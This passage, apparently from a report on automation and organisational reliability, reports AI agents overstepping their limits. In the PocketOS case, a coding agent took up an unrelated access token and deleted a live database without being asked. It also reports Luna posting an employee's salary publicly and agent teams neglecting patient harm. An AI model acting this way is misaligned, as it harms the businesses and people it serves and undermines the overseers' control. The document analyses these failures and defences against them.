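Apollo Go suspended its service throughout Wuhan on 1 April. The government's response also affected companies whose cars had not stopped. Officials from three national agencies met representatives of cities with robotaxis, told them to review their own operations, and suspended new permits for driverless vehicles, according to unnamed people cited in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new test projects or expand to new cities. Services that already had permits continued, including those of Baidu's rivals Pony AI and WeRide.

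Some cities began issuing permits again after the industry-wide review finished in late June, as The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported in July. One of the first went to the company Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. In August, Shanghai announced plans for a leading zone for advanced autonomous driving, according to Global Times' *Chinese companies gear up to shape a global ecosystem* (2026). Permits have returned gradually, and information about both the halt and the return comes mainly from unnamed sources.

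Apollo Go's return to Wuhan was also partial. Residents saw its cars on the roads from early July, some with safety drivers. By early August they could book rides in three districts away from the busiest part of the city. In Caidian, one of the three, some users waited a long time without getting a car.

New rules may have a more lasting effect than the halt. A draft national standard, completed in June, would require a car to handle a poor connection or a failure of remote assistance by itself. This addresses the weakness seen in both cities, but its effect would depend largely on whether regulators accept stopping in a traffic lane as handling the problem.

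A proposed revision of China's road traffic law would hold a car's manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations that occur while the car is driving itself, unless the company can show that the automation was not involved. The revision had its first reading in August. A week earlier, Apollo Go updated its terms of service to list network faults, hacking and power failures among the risks that passengers accept when they book.

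### Stoppages weighed against crashes

Waymo told the San Francisco hearing that its cars had 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death in the city than human drivers. At that rate, if human drivers had 25 such crashes over a given distance, Waymo's cars would have three. Fleet-wide stoppages over the same distance would have to cause as much harm as 22 such crashes to cancel the benefit.

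The reported harm in both cities was much smaller. Police in Wuhan recorded no injuries, and accounts of the San Francisco blackout describe a delayed ambulance but no resulting death or injury. If Waymo's figure is roughly right, replacing its cars with human drivers to avoid occasional gridlock would probably lead to more injuries.

Baidu's figures are harder to use because the company did not give a rate for human drivers on the same roads. By the end of June 2026, its driverless cars had averaged one airbag deployment per 14.4 million kilometres, according to am730's *蘿蔔快跑於8月與港鐵及機管局測試 複雜路段仍穩定運行*. That is about 17 deployments over the 240 million kilometres they had driven without a person at the wheel, which suggests that severe crashes are rare.

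Both companies supplied their own figures, and crash rates omit some kinds of harm. If a patient dies because a robotaxi delayed an ambulance, the death will not appear in the car's crash record. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation, which found that the cars may reduce many of the risks of human driving but also disrupt emergency services and have close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

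Regulators are also still finding faults in the driving itself. Waymo updated its whole fleet in November 2025 to stop cars from illegally passing school buses. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reported that the US road safety agency later opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after it. In November 2026, California ordered Waymo to stop driving on freeways, citing an "imminent hazard", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). The company linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101.

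A good record in ordinary traffic is also weak evidence of how the cars would perform in a disaster, because very few of their millions of miles were driven in one. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told Reuters that after the blackout, regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. In an earthquake, the cars might face dark traffic signals, damaged roads and a failed phone network all at once, when the city would have few ambulances or dispatchers to spare.

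## AI agents with authority over live business systems

The designers of robotaxis, engine computers and flight-plan systems decided in advance what each system could act on. An AI agent is a program in which a language model receives a goal and some tools, then chooses actions one at a time, examining each result before choosing the next, until it treats the job as finished. Nobody lists the actions beforehand, so the agent may run commands, edit files, send messages and place orders in unplanned combinations, which is much of its appeal.

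An agent's effective authority depends on the credentials it can reach, so it is hard to tell from the agent's job description. Suppose an online shop replaces its refund software with an agent, tells it to refund claims under £50, and gives it the manager's login because the refund page requires one. The same login can change prices, export the customer list and close the shop's account. The agent can therefore do all of these things, as well as anything allowed by a password it finds in the shop's files. Its instructions make these actions less likely but don't make them impossible.

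### Nine seconds at PocketOS

According to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's live database on 24 April 2026. PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane.

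The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the service used for testing, when it encountered a credential mismatch. Without being asked to delete anything, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. To do this, it searched for an access token, which works as a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway's system also accepted it for deleting storage and didn't require confirmation. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

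Railway kept the volume's ordinary backups in the volume itself. The newest copy that Crane could restore was three months old.

The next day, a Saturday, people arrived at rental offices to collect cars, but the staff had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. They could do this only because other companies' systems held parts of the same information. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment service was still billing them.

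IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* (2026) reported that systems were offline for more than 30 hours. But Crane used that figure for the time he had waited for Railway to tell him whether it could recover the data. By then he had loaded the old backup, and his customers were working again with large gaps in their records. He did not state how long the service was completely down.

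### What each company said

Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) described the recovery as apparently complete, and Mahmoud Abdelwahab's account for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, states that the customer has all its data back. The lasting harm was therefore the disrupted weekend and the repair work, rather than the three months of reservations Crane had thought were lost.

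The two companies described the weaknesses differently.

| Point | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | One command, with no confirmation | Immediate through the programming interface, but reversible for 48 hours through the website |
| Token | Every token had complete access, and nothing warned him | Narrower tokens existed, but the process did not make the choice obvious |
| Backups | Deleted with the volume | Made to look unavailable, while separate disaster backups existed off site |

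Railway and Crane could both be right about the token, because they were describing different limits. Railway's narrower tokens restrict a program to one workspace, project or environment, while Crane wanted tokens restricted to particular operations. A program with a token that allowed every operation within the live project, and nothing outside it, might still have deleted the live database.

Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic, so the claim that Cursor's safeguards failed rests on Crane's account, which points to Cursor's advertised protections against destructive commands. Crane also published what he called the agent's confession, in which it listed the rules it had broken. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did, because a language model asked to explain its actions produces a plausible explanation that may not match their cause. The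 deletion command, which Crane and Railway both published, is firmer evidence.

The Daily WTF, a site about software blunders, also criticised PocketOS for storing the token with its code. Crane said he would never have stored it there if he had known what it could do. But an employee or a thief who opened that file would have had the same power as the agent.

Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the programming interface, and it delays deletion of the backups too.

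### Two questions PocketOS could have asked

A task analysis for managing web domains would have listed "a Railway token" as the access needed, and an analyst could easily have stopped there. Asking what else someone can do with the token exposes the problem. PocketOS could have answered that question by creating a disposable volume in a test project and trying to delete it with the token.

The analyst discovers the problem with the shared backup when considering how to restore service and asking, "If this volume disappeared, where would we get the data?" The answer was available in Railway's documentation, which stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups.

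If a company loses its live data, it can recover everything up to its last independent backup. With a nightly copy at another hosting company, PocketOS would have had to reconstruct at most one day of bookings instead of about 90 days. The agent would also have to be unable to reach the copy's credentials, or one search through the files could expose the credentials for both the live system and the copy.

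### An AI shopkeeper

At PocketOS, an agent went far beyond a small task. In an experiment, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, deliberately gave an agent a whole business to run. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment.

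The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and dealt with customers over the office messaging system. Its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, were to make a profit and keep its balance from falling below zero. Andon Labs' staff stocked the shelves and, without telling the agent, acted as its wholesaler.

The shop lost money, and Anthropic attributes the steepest fall to metal cubes that Claudius bought and then sold for less than it had paid. Customers talked Claudius into giving them discount codes and free goods. It announced that it would stop offering the codes, but resumed within days. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it also told people to send payments to an account that did not exist. All these mistakes were within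 its authority, so an access token with narrower permissions would not have prevented them.

The second phase used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, with better tools for tracking costs and customers. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, according to Anthropic's second report, also titled *Project Vend* (2025). Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions together, so it cannot tell how much each contributed, but it considers one of the most effective changes to be a rule that Claudius must research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic also kept Claudius away from any payment page, so a person had to be involved in every purchase.

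Anthropic added a second agent as chief executive, with less success. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the new agent approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeping agent and had many of the same blind spots, much as Britain's backup flight-plan computer had the same flaw as the primary one. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

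### From a fridge to a shop on Union Street

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a full-sized successor, in San Francisco. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a corporate card and a shop on a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Luna, which ran on Claude models, chose the goods and hired the staff. People signed the lease and helped with permits. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna failed to schedule anyone for opening day but found an employee to come in at the last minute.

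After about five months, just over $60,000 of the budget remained. Sales had brought in about $20,000, and the AI had cost about the same, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Five months' rent comes to $37,500, so the shop would have struggled under most managers.

Luna recommended dismissing an employee, and people reviewed and carried out the decision, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). Headlines in August, however, announced that Luna had fired the worker. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna had lost track of the attendance policy it had written. It recommended dismissal after Andon Labs' staff prompted it to search for existing policies and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Andon Labs also had to step in several times because Luna did not reliably follow employment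 law, etailment reported.

Luna's page *On Running a Real Business* states that the agent approves stock orders and schedule changes on its own and owns the outcomes. The agent does decide a great deal, but Andon Labs employs the staff, holds the lease and bears the losses, so people remain responsible. People also keep much of the control. Felix, a clerk quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), said it was almost as if he ran the store and an AI had a checklist.

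The same company's café in Stockholm started with an agent running on Google's Gemini. According to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), the agent arranged electricity, internet and a permit for outdoor seating, but later ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. Andon Labs said that older orders had dropped out of the text the model could consider at one time. An agent running a business may need any fact from the past year, whereas the designers of an engine computer know which measurements it needs.

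### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, which might be expected to catch one another's mistakes. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine, made up of a project manager and eight programmers that all ran on the same model.

In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. The test group had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so even perfect software that treated only the 27 patients needed to reach the target would cost

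(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 a patient.

The agents had to choose between safety and cost because they could not meet both goals. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught by the teams' software was on average 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. In a group with 28 cases, the teams' software would miss about 17 more. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two. But when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. A company therefore can't use tests of one agent to predict how a team will behave, or assume that a stronger model will close the gap.

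The researchers attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a shared problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished software on real data, notice that it would harm patients and try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task. The link was weaker in the news task, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

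Neither having agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a safety specification for the whole system before dividing up the work, and to make one programmer the safety lead, responsible for the finished product and allowed to change any file. All the models were Anthropic's, and the goals were designed to be impossible to meet together, so the effect may be larger or smaller in ordinary work.

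The PocketOS agent made the opposite mistake by acting outside its task when it should have stopped and asked. An instruction to stay within the task might have prevented that deletion, but it could also encourage a team to ignore a problem that falls between two tasks. The safety lead avoids this conflict because it has a wider task and the access it requires. That access also makes its mistakes more dangerous, so it would need to work where others can undo its changes.

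### When the supplier withdraws the model

A company can lose its agents even when they have made no errors. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The government was concerned about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use in cybersecurity, according to the National Law Review (2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

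TechTarget's *Anthropic models' foreign national ban exposes AI dependency risks* points out that the harm was limited because Fable 5 had been available for only three days. Few customers had had time to build much around it, and Anthropic's other models still worked. Some organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. By July, Fable 5 was back in use, and Luna was running on it.

Losing a model after a year of use could be much worse. Hamilton Mann of the Artificial Integrity Institute told TechTarget that companies can plan around an export rule they know in advance, but that losing a model they already use is more like a supplier abruptly ending deliveries. Some companies may not know they depend on an affected model. The National Law Review advises them to check sales platforms, coding tools and internal programs, especially those that automatically adopt the newest version.

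A second model kept ready as a backup, as is usually advised, may answer requests but do the work less well. Suppose a company's agents handle 200 customer cases a day, and the substitute can handle only 70% of them properly. That leaves 60 for people. If the remaining staff can deal with 40, the backlog grows by 20 a day and reaches 240 after 12 working days. A company can find its own figures by switching to the substitute for a morning while the main model is still available. To protect against losing the supplier altogether, the substitute must come from a different one.

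### Better models or tighter limits

Crane anticipated the objection that he should have used a better model, and answered that he was using the best one on sale. Stronger models have since come out, which weakens his answer somewhat. One deletion also isn't enough to estimate an error rate, because nobody has published how many similar tasks agents completed safely. A more capable model may well be more likely to check which environment a volume belongs to, or to ask before deleting it. The improvement in Project Vend is consistent with this, although better tools and procedures also contributed.

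Companies tend to give more work to agents that make fewer mistakes. Suppose a company's agents carry out 50,000 tasks a year and one task in 100,000 ends in a destructive error, or one every two years. A model ten times as reliable would reduce this to one every 20 years. If the company then gives its agents ten times as many tasks, it is back to one every two years, and its staff may have become less practised at recovery.

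Access limits and separate backups reduce the harm from each error, whichever model makes it, and also protect against employees and intruders. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026) calls such deletions failures of the tools rather than the agents. He wrote for a company that sells database tools, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but the PocketOS case largely supports him. A token that could only manage domains would have prevented the deletion, and a 48-hour delay would have made it easy to reverse.

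These protections have drawbacks and limits. Delaying deletions may disrupt automated programs that rely on them taking effect at once, and someone has to set up and maintain narrow permissions. A delay also helps only if someone notices the deletion in time. PocketOS noticed quickly because its service stopped working. But if an agent deletes a rarely used archive at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody looks until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours will have passed and a 48-hour delay will have expired.

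Limits are also less effective when the harm comes from the agent's assigned work. A spending cap kept Luna from losing more than its budget, much as AWS's limits on automated changes are meant to contain a bad update, but it could not make the agent run the shop well. Luna was still too lenient when running on a stronger model. In July, when it was using Fable 5, an employee opened the shop 91 minutes late and the agent recorded no issue.

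Some actions cannot be undone. Luna posted an employee's salary in a public channel, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. A manager could delete the message, but only after colleagues had read it. To prevent such disclosures, Andon Labs would have to deny the agent access to salaries or have a person approve messages that contain them.

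## How the reliability of the whole organisation changes

Automation usually makes failures rarer, but it can still make the organisation less reliable, because each failure can last longer and leave fewer people to carry on the work. An organisation that only counts failures will not notice this loss of reliability.

### Equal averages and unequal worst cases

A simple estimate of what failures cost is

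expected annual loss = failures a year × hours per failure × loss per hour.

A hypothetical wholesaler supplies cafés and receives 100 orders an hour, eight hours a day. Each order earns it £20, and a café that can't place an order buys from a rival. A complete stop therefore costs £2,000 an hour. Unlike the unpaid invoices in the earlier example, these orders do not wait in a backlog.

At first, five clerks take the orders by telephone. About twice a month, a fault with the telephones or the stock list stops them all for half an hour. The company then replaces the clerks with ordering software, which fails only once every two years. When it does, the repair takes 24 working hours, or three days.

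| | Telephone desk | Ordering software |
|---|---|---|
| Failures a year | 24 | 0.5 |
| Hours per failure | 0.5 | 24 |
| Loss per hour | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Expected annual loss | £24,000 | £24,000 |
| Loss from one failure | £1,000 | £48,000 |

The software fails one forty-eighth as often as the telephone desk, but each failure costs 48 times as much. If the wholesaler has £40,000 in the bank, it can cover the loss from any failure of the desk, but one failure of the software could leave it unable to pay its staff.

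The software's losses also vary more from year to year. If failures happen at random, the telephone desk's annual loss will be within £5,000 of the average in about three years out of four. The software will cause no loss in 61% of years, a loss of £48,000 in 30%, and at least £96,000 in 9%. There is a 37% chance that its first two years will pass without a failure, and a manager could easily take two such years as proof that the company no longer needs anyone who can take orders by hand.

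The formula probably understates the cost of the long failure, because it uses the same cost for every hour. A café that buys from a rival during a half-hour failure will probably come back, but after three days it may have opened an account with the rival.

The wholesaler may still have been right to automate. Five clerks' wages would come to far more than £24,000 a year, so the savings could cover several such failures, provided the company survives the first one.

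### How a better system can cost more

The wholesaler can reduce its losses when the automation fails by keeping some clerks who can still take orders. If each clerk can handle 20 orders an hour, the wholesaler loses £20 for each order that hour beyond the number its clerks can handle together.

| Clerks available | Fallback capacity (orders an hour) | Loss from one 24-hour failure | Expected annual loss |
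|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | £48,000 | £24,000 |
| 1 | 20 | £38,400 | £19,200 |
| 3 | 60 | £19,200 | £9,600 |
| 5 | 100 | £0 | £0 |

Each available clerk saves an average of £4,800 a year, much less than a clerk's pay, so employing people only to wait for a failure would be wasteful. Keeping clerks available is worthwhile if they do other useful work, such as visiting customers, and can return to the telephones when needed.

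Suppose the company has three such clerks, and then buys a better version of the software that fails once every four years. Since failures are now so rare, it lets the clerks go. Its engineers also have less practice at repairs, so each one takes 36 hours instead of 24. The software is out of use for an average of nine hours a year, down from 12, so it has improved on both of the usual measures. But the expected annual loss is now

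0.25 × 36 × £2,000 = £18,000,

compared with £9,600 before. The loss from one failure has risen from £19,200 to £72,000. The better software did not cause this by itself. If the company had kept the three clerks, its expected loss would have fallen to £7,200, even with the longer repairs.

### Taking over from automation in the laboratory

The wholesaler's figures are based on the assumption that clerks who return to the telephones work as fast as they used to. Bainbridge doubted that people could, and researchers have since tested how the degree of automation affects people's performance when the automation fails.

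The largest synthesis of those tests is the 2014 review that Jamieson and Skraaning criticised, which covered 18 experiments. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, published in 2020 by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, defended the review's findings, which three of them had helped to produce. The main result, which they call the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder, is that more automation improves performance while everything works but worsens it when the automation fails.

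Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more of a function or also took on later functions, such as choosing an action as well as interpreting data. The researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and calculated how each measure correlated with that ranking. A correlation of +1 means the measure always rose with more automation, and −1 means it always fell.

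| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after a person took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

The benefit in normal operation is the clearest result. The takeover result is weaker. With more automation, takeover performance fell in five of the nine experiments, changed little or not at all in three, and improved in one. The awareness result only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the workload result just missed it.

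The harm seemed greatest when automation went from interpreting information to choosing what to do. In the experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation with performance after a takeover was −0.90. This would matter a great deal for full authority, but only two of those experiments measured takeover, and the researchers looked for the pattern after seeing the results. They also found no experiment that trained people by letting them experience automation failures, so the analysis can't show how much such training would help.

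### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the prediction on licensed nuclear crews instead of students, in a full-scale control room simulator. The crews worked through realistic procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. Contrary to the prediction, their awareness of the situation improved with more automation. The degree of automation had no detectable effect on their workload or on how they dealt with a failure.

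Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a proper test, because the computer support never failed. A valve in the plant did not close, and the crews still had the computer's help in dealing with it. The study also had only eight crews in each condition, which might be too few to reveal a difference, and it did not measure routine performance. Its test of awareness asked which readings were important, but not their current values. The operators' own ratings suggested that they did feel less involved with more automation.

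The objection about the valve is the most damaging. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a trained crew can still handle some other fault while the automation is working, but it provides little evidence about what happens when the automation itself fails. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe and colleagues also found benefits in a complex control task. People reported less workload as automation increased, in both normal and disrupted periods, and performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. They thought an intermediate level might provide much of the benefit more cheaply.

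The evidence on either side of this dispute is even less useful to a company that has dismissed its operators. Every participant in the experiments was already at the controls and had the equipment, access and recent instruction that the task required. The experiments therefore cover the first minutes of a takeover by someone who is present, but not the hours it may take to find a former employee or what that person can still do after a year in another job.

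### Doctors who had used AI for three months

Skill loss in real work is harder to study, because few organisations regularly switch their automation off. Four endoscopy centres in Poland did so as part of a trial. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer. From late 2021, AI marked suspected growths on the screen during examinations on some dates but not others.

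*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The detection rate was still lower after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

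The researchers suggest that doctors who came to rely on the AI became less attentive without it. But the doctors were also much busier. Poland suspended a screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, so they could not check whether the doctors had begun to hurry.

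The detection rate in examinations with AI was 25.3%, which is higher than the 22.4% without AI in the same months but lower than the 28.4% before the AI arrived. Something that affected every examination, such as a busier schedule, could explain why both rates were lower than before, though the difference between 25.3% and 28.4% could be due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas (the growths most likely to become dangerous) per examination hardly changed.

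*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in this Polish study. A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), had a different result. It followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp 5 millimetres or larger.

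| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's polyp detection rate differed significantly from its starting level, after adjusting for differences between patients. Three of the experienced doctors found polyps more often than at the start, and three found them less often.

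The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. They also cite work by Okumura and colleagues in which detection rates without AI did not fall over three years, although the doctors could meanwhile have improved for other reasons. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a modest change, because three of the less experienced doctors performed only 14, 17 and 25 examinations after the AI was removed.

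In both countries, the doctors still did nearly all of the job themselves. They guided the camera, studied the screen and decided what to remove, while the AI highlighted possible growths. When automation has full authority, people may go years without doing any of these things.

### When the workers have left

The number of people left can matter much more than how much skill they have lost. In the Polish study, the detection rate fell by about 21% of its original level. If the wholesaler's five clerks slowed down by the same proportion, they would take 79 orders an hour instead of 100. If four of them had left and the fifth had lost no speed, the company would take 20. Detecting growths and taking orders are different skills, so this only compares the sizes of the two effects.

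Former employees may be willing to help, but they have new jobs, their logins no longer work, and prices and products have changed since they left. None of the studies above measured how quickly former employees could restore a service. An organisation could find out by running a drill, as in the invoice example.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

Two schools of thought in the study of organisations disagree about how far good management can prevent disasters in complicated systems.

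The sociologist Charles Perrow presented the more pessimistic view in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, which he wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He classified systems by their complexity and how tightly they are coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the one before, leaving little time or spare material to interrupt a failure. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will sooner or later have a serious accident, however careful its staff are. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add parts that can interact.

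He also thought that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled need two incompatible kinds of management. People close to a complex system need the freedom to work out what is happening and improvise, but a tightly coupled system needs people to follow a prepared response at once, which calls for central control.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, were more hopeful. They studied US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity companies, which ran dangerous systems with few serious accidents, and called them high-reliability organisations. These organisations had more people and equipment than routine work required, trained constantly, and treated small errors as warnings. They also dealt with Perrow's conflict by moving authority around. A carrier has a strict chain of command, but even a junior sailor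 who notices a danger can halt flights from the deck. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later named this habit "deference to expertise", meaning that in an emergency whoever knows most about the problem makes the decision, whatever their rank.

Both accounts are difficult to test. Perrow's theory does not predict when an accident will happen, so a long safe period doesn't refute it. The Berkeley group chose organisations with good records, so it can't show that their habits produced those records. In his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, the political scientist Scott Sagan examined the US military's handling of nuclear weapons. The military had never had an accidental nuclear detonation, but he found a series of close calls, some involving the safety systems.

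Jamieson and Skraaning share Perrow's view that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and they consider the behaviour of complex systems essentially unpredictable. These views help to explain their doubts about levels of automation.

In terms of the loss formula, Perrow mainly explains why the number of failures will never reach zero, while the Berkeley research is more useful for reducing the length and cost of each one. Britain's flight-plan failure illustrates both. Two systems interacted in a way that the engineers on duty did not understand, as Perrow would expect. The supplier's engineers did understand it, and an organisation that deferred to expertise would have called them sooner.

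Giving software full authority makes the high-reliability approach harder to apply. Staff on a carrier become experts by doing the work every day, and the spare people are useful because they do it too. When software takes over the daily work, a manager can cut expertise and spare capacity without any immediate effect. Perrow's approach depends less on the staff. An organisation can loosen the coupling by holding more stock, allowing more time between steps or dividing one large system into several that fail separately. The wholesaler, for instance, could keep a standing order for each café and deliver it whenever the software is down.

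### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American stockbroking firm that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its software made millions of unwanted trades, and within a year the firm had lost its independence. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, described the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

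The software was a router, which received customers' orders, split them into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. Knight had written new code for it to replace an old function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code reused the on-off setting that had once activated Power Peg. In the days before the launch, a technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

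When the market opened, orders with that setting activated Power Peg on the eighth server. The old function was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted them and had not retested the function, so the server kept sending orders. While handling 212 customer orders, the router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million.

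People had several chances to limit the damage. From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Senior employees then saw huge holdings building up in an account with a limit of $2 million, but their monitoring tool did not display the limit, raise an alarm or stop the trading. Knight also had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. While staff searched for the cause, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working, and those servers began using Power Peg too.

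Knight's earlier losses would have been a poor guide to its loss in 2012. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk accidentally used test data to set prices, and the 2012 loss was about 61 times as large. After the 2011 loss, Knight corrected the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but it did not examine whether other systems could send bad orders.

Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013). The trading losses did far more harm and left Knight short of the capital regulators require. On 1 July 2013, its parent company combined with another trading firm, GETCO, to form KCG Holdings.

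More clerks would not have helped Knight, because the harm came from trades the system should not have made. The firm needed to stop trading quickly, and with the failure costing $10 million a minute, staff had little time to diagnose it. The SEC pointed out that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. An automatic limit on the account would also have worked without anyone understanding the fault. The case therefore supports giving the system authority to stop itself and staff clear permission to disconnect it.

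### Rules for keeping a service running

Financial regulators in Britain and the European Union now require firms to plan for the loss of the systems they depend on. The British rules start from the services customers receive. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Operational resilience* (2026) defines an "important business service" as one whose disruption could cause intolerable harm to a firm's clients or threaten the financial system. A bank's payments service would be a typical example.

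For each of these services, the firm sets an "impact tolerance", the most disruption it can allow before the harm becomes intolerable. The tolerance must include a length of time. Much as in a task analysis, the firm identifies the people, processes, technology, premises and information that the service needs. It also tests whether it could stay within the tolerance in a severe but plausible disruption. Banks, insurers, payment companies and others had until 31 March 2025 to do enough of this work to stay within their tolerances.

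An impact tolerance distinguishes between the two arrangements that had the same expected annual loss. The wholesaler is not a financial firm, but suppose it set a tolerance of eight hours without being able to take orders. Only the software's 24-hour failure would exceed that limit, since the telephone desk's failures last half an hour. The company would have to repair the software faster or find another way to take orders, even though such failures are rare.

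The rules do not require a manual fallback. A firm can use a second data centre, another supplier or clerks, as long as the service recovers in time. This is sensible, since clerks could not process a large bank's payments by hand. But a firm whose backup is a second copy of the same software remains exposed to common-cause failure, so its tests need to include a fault that disables both copies.

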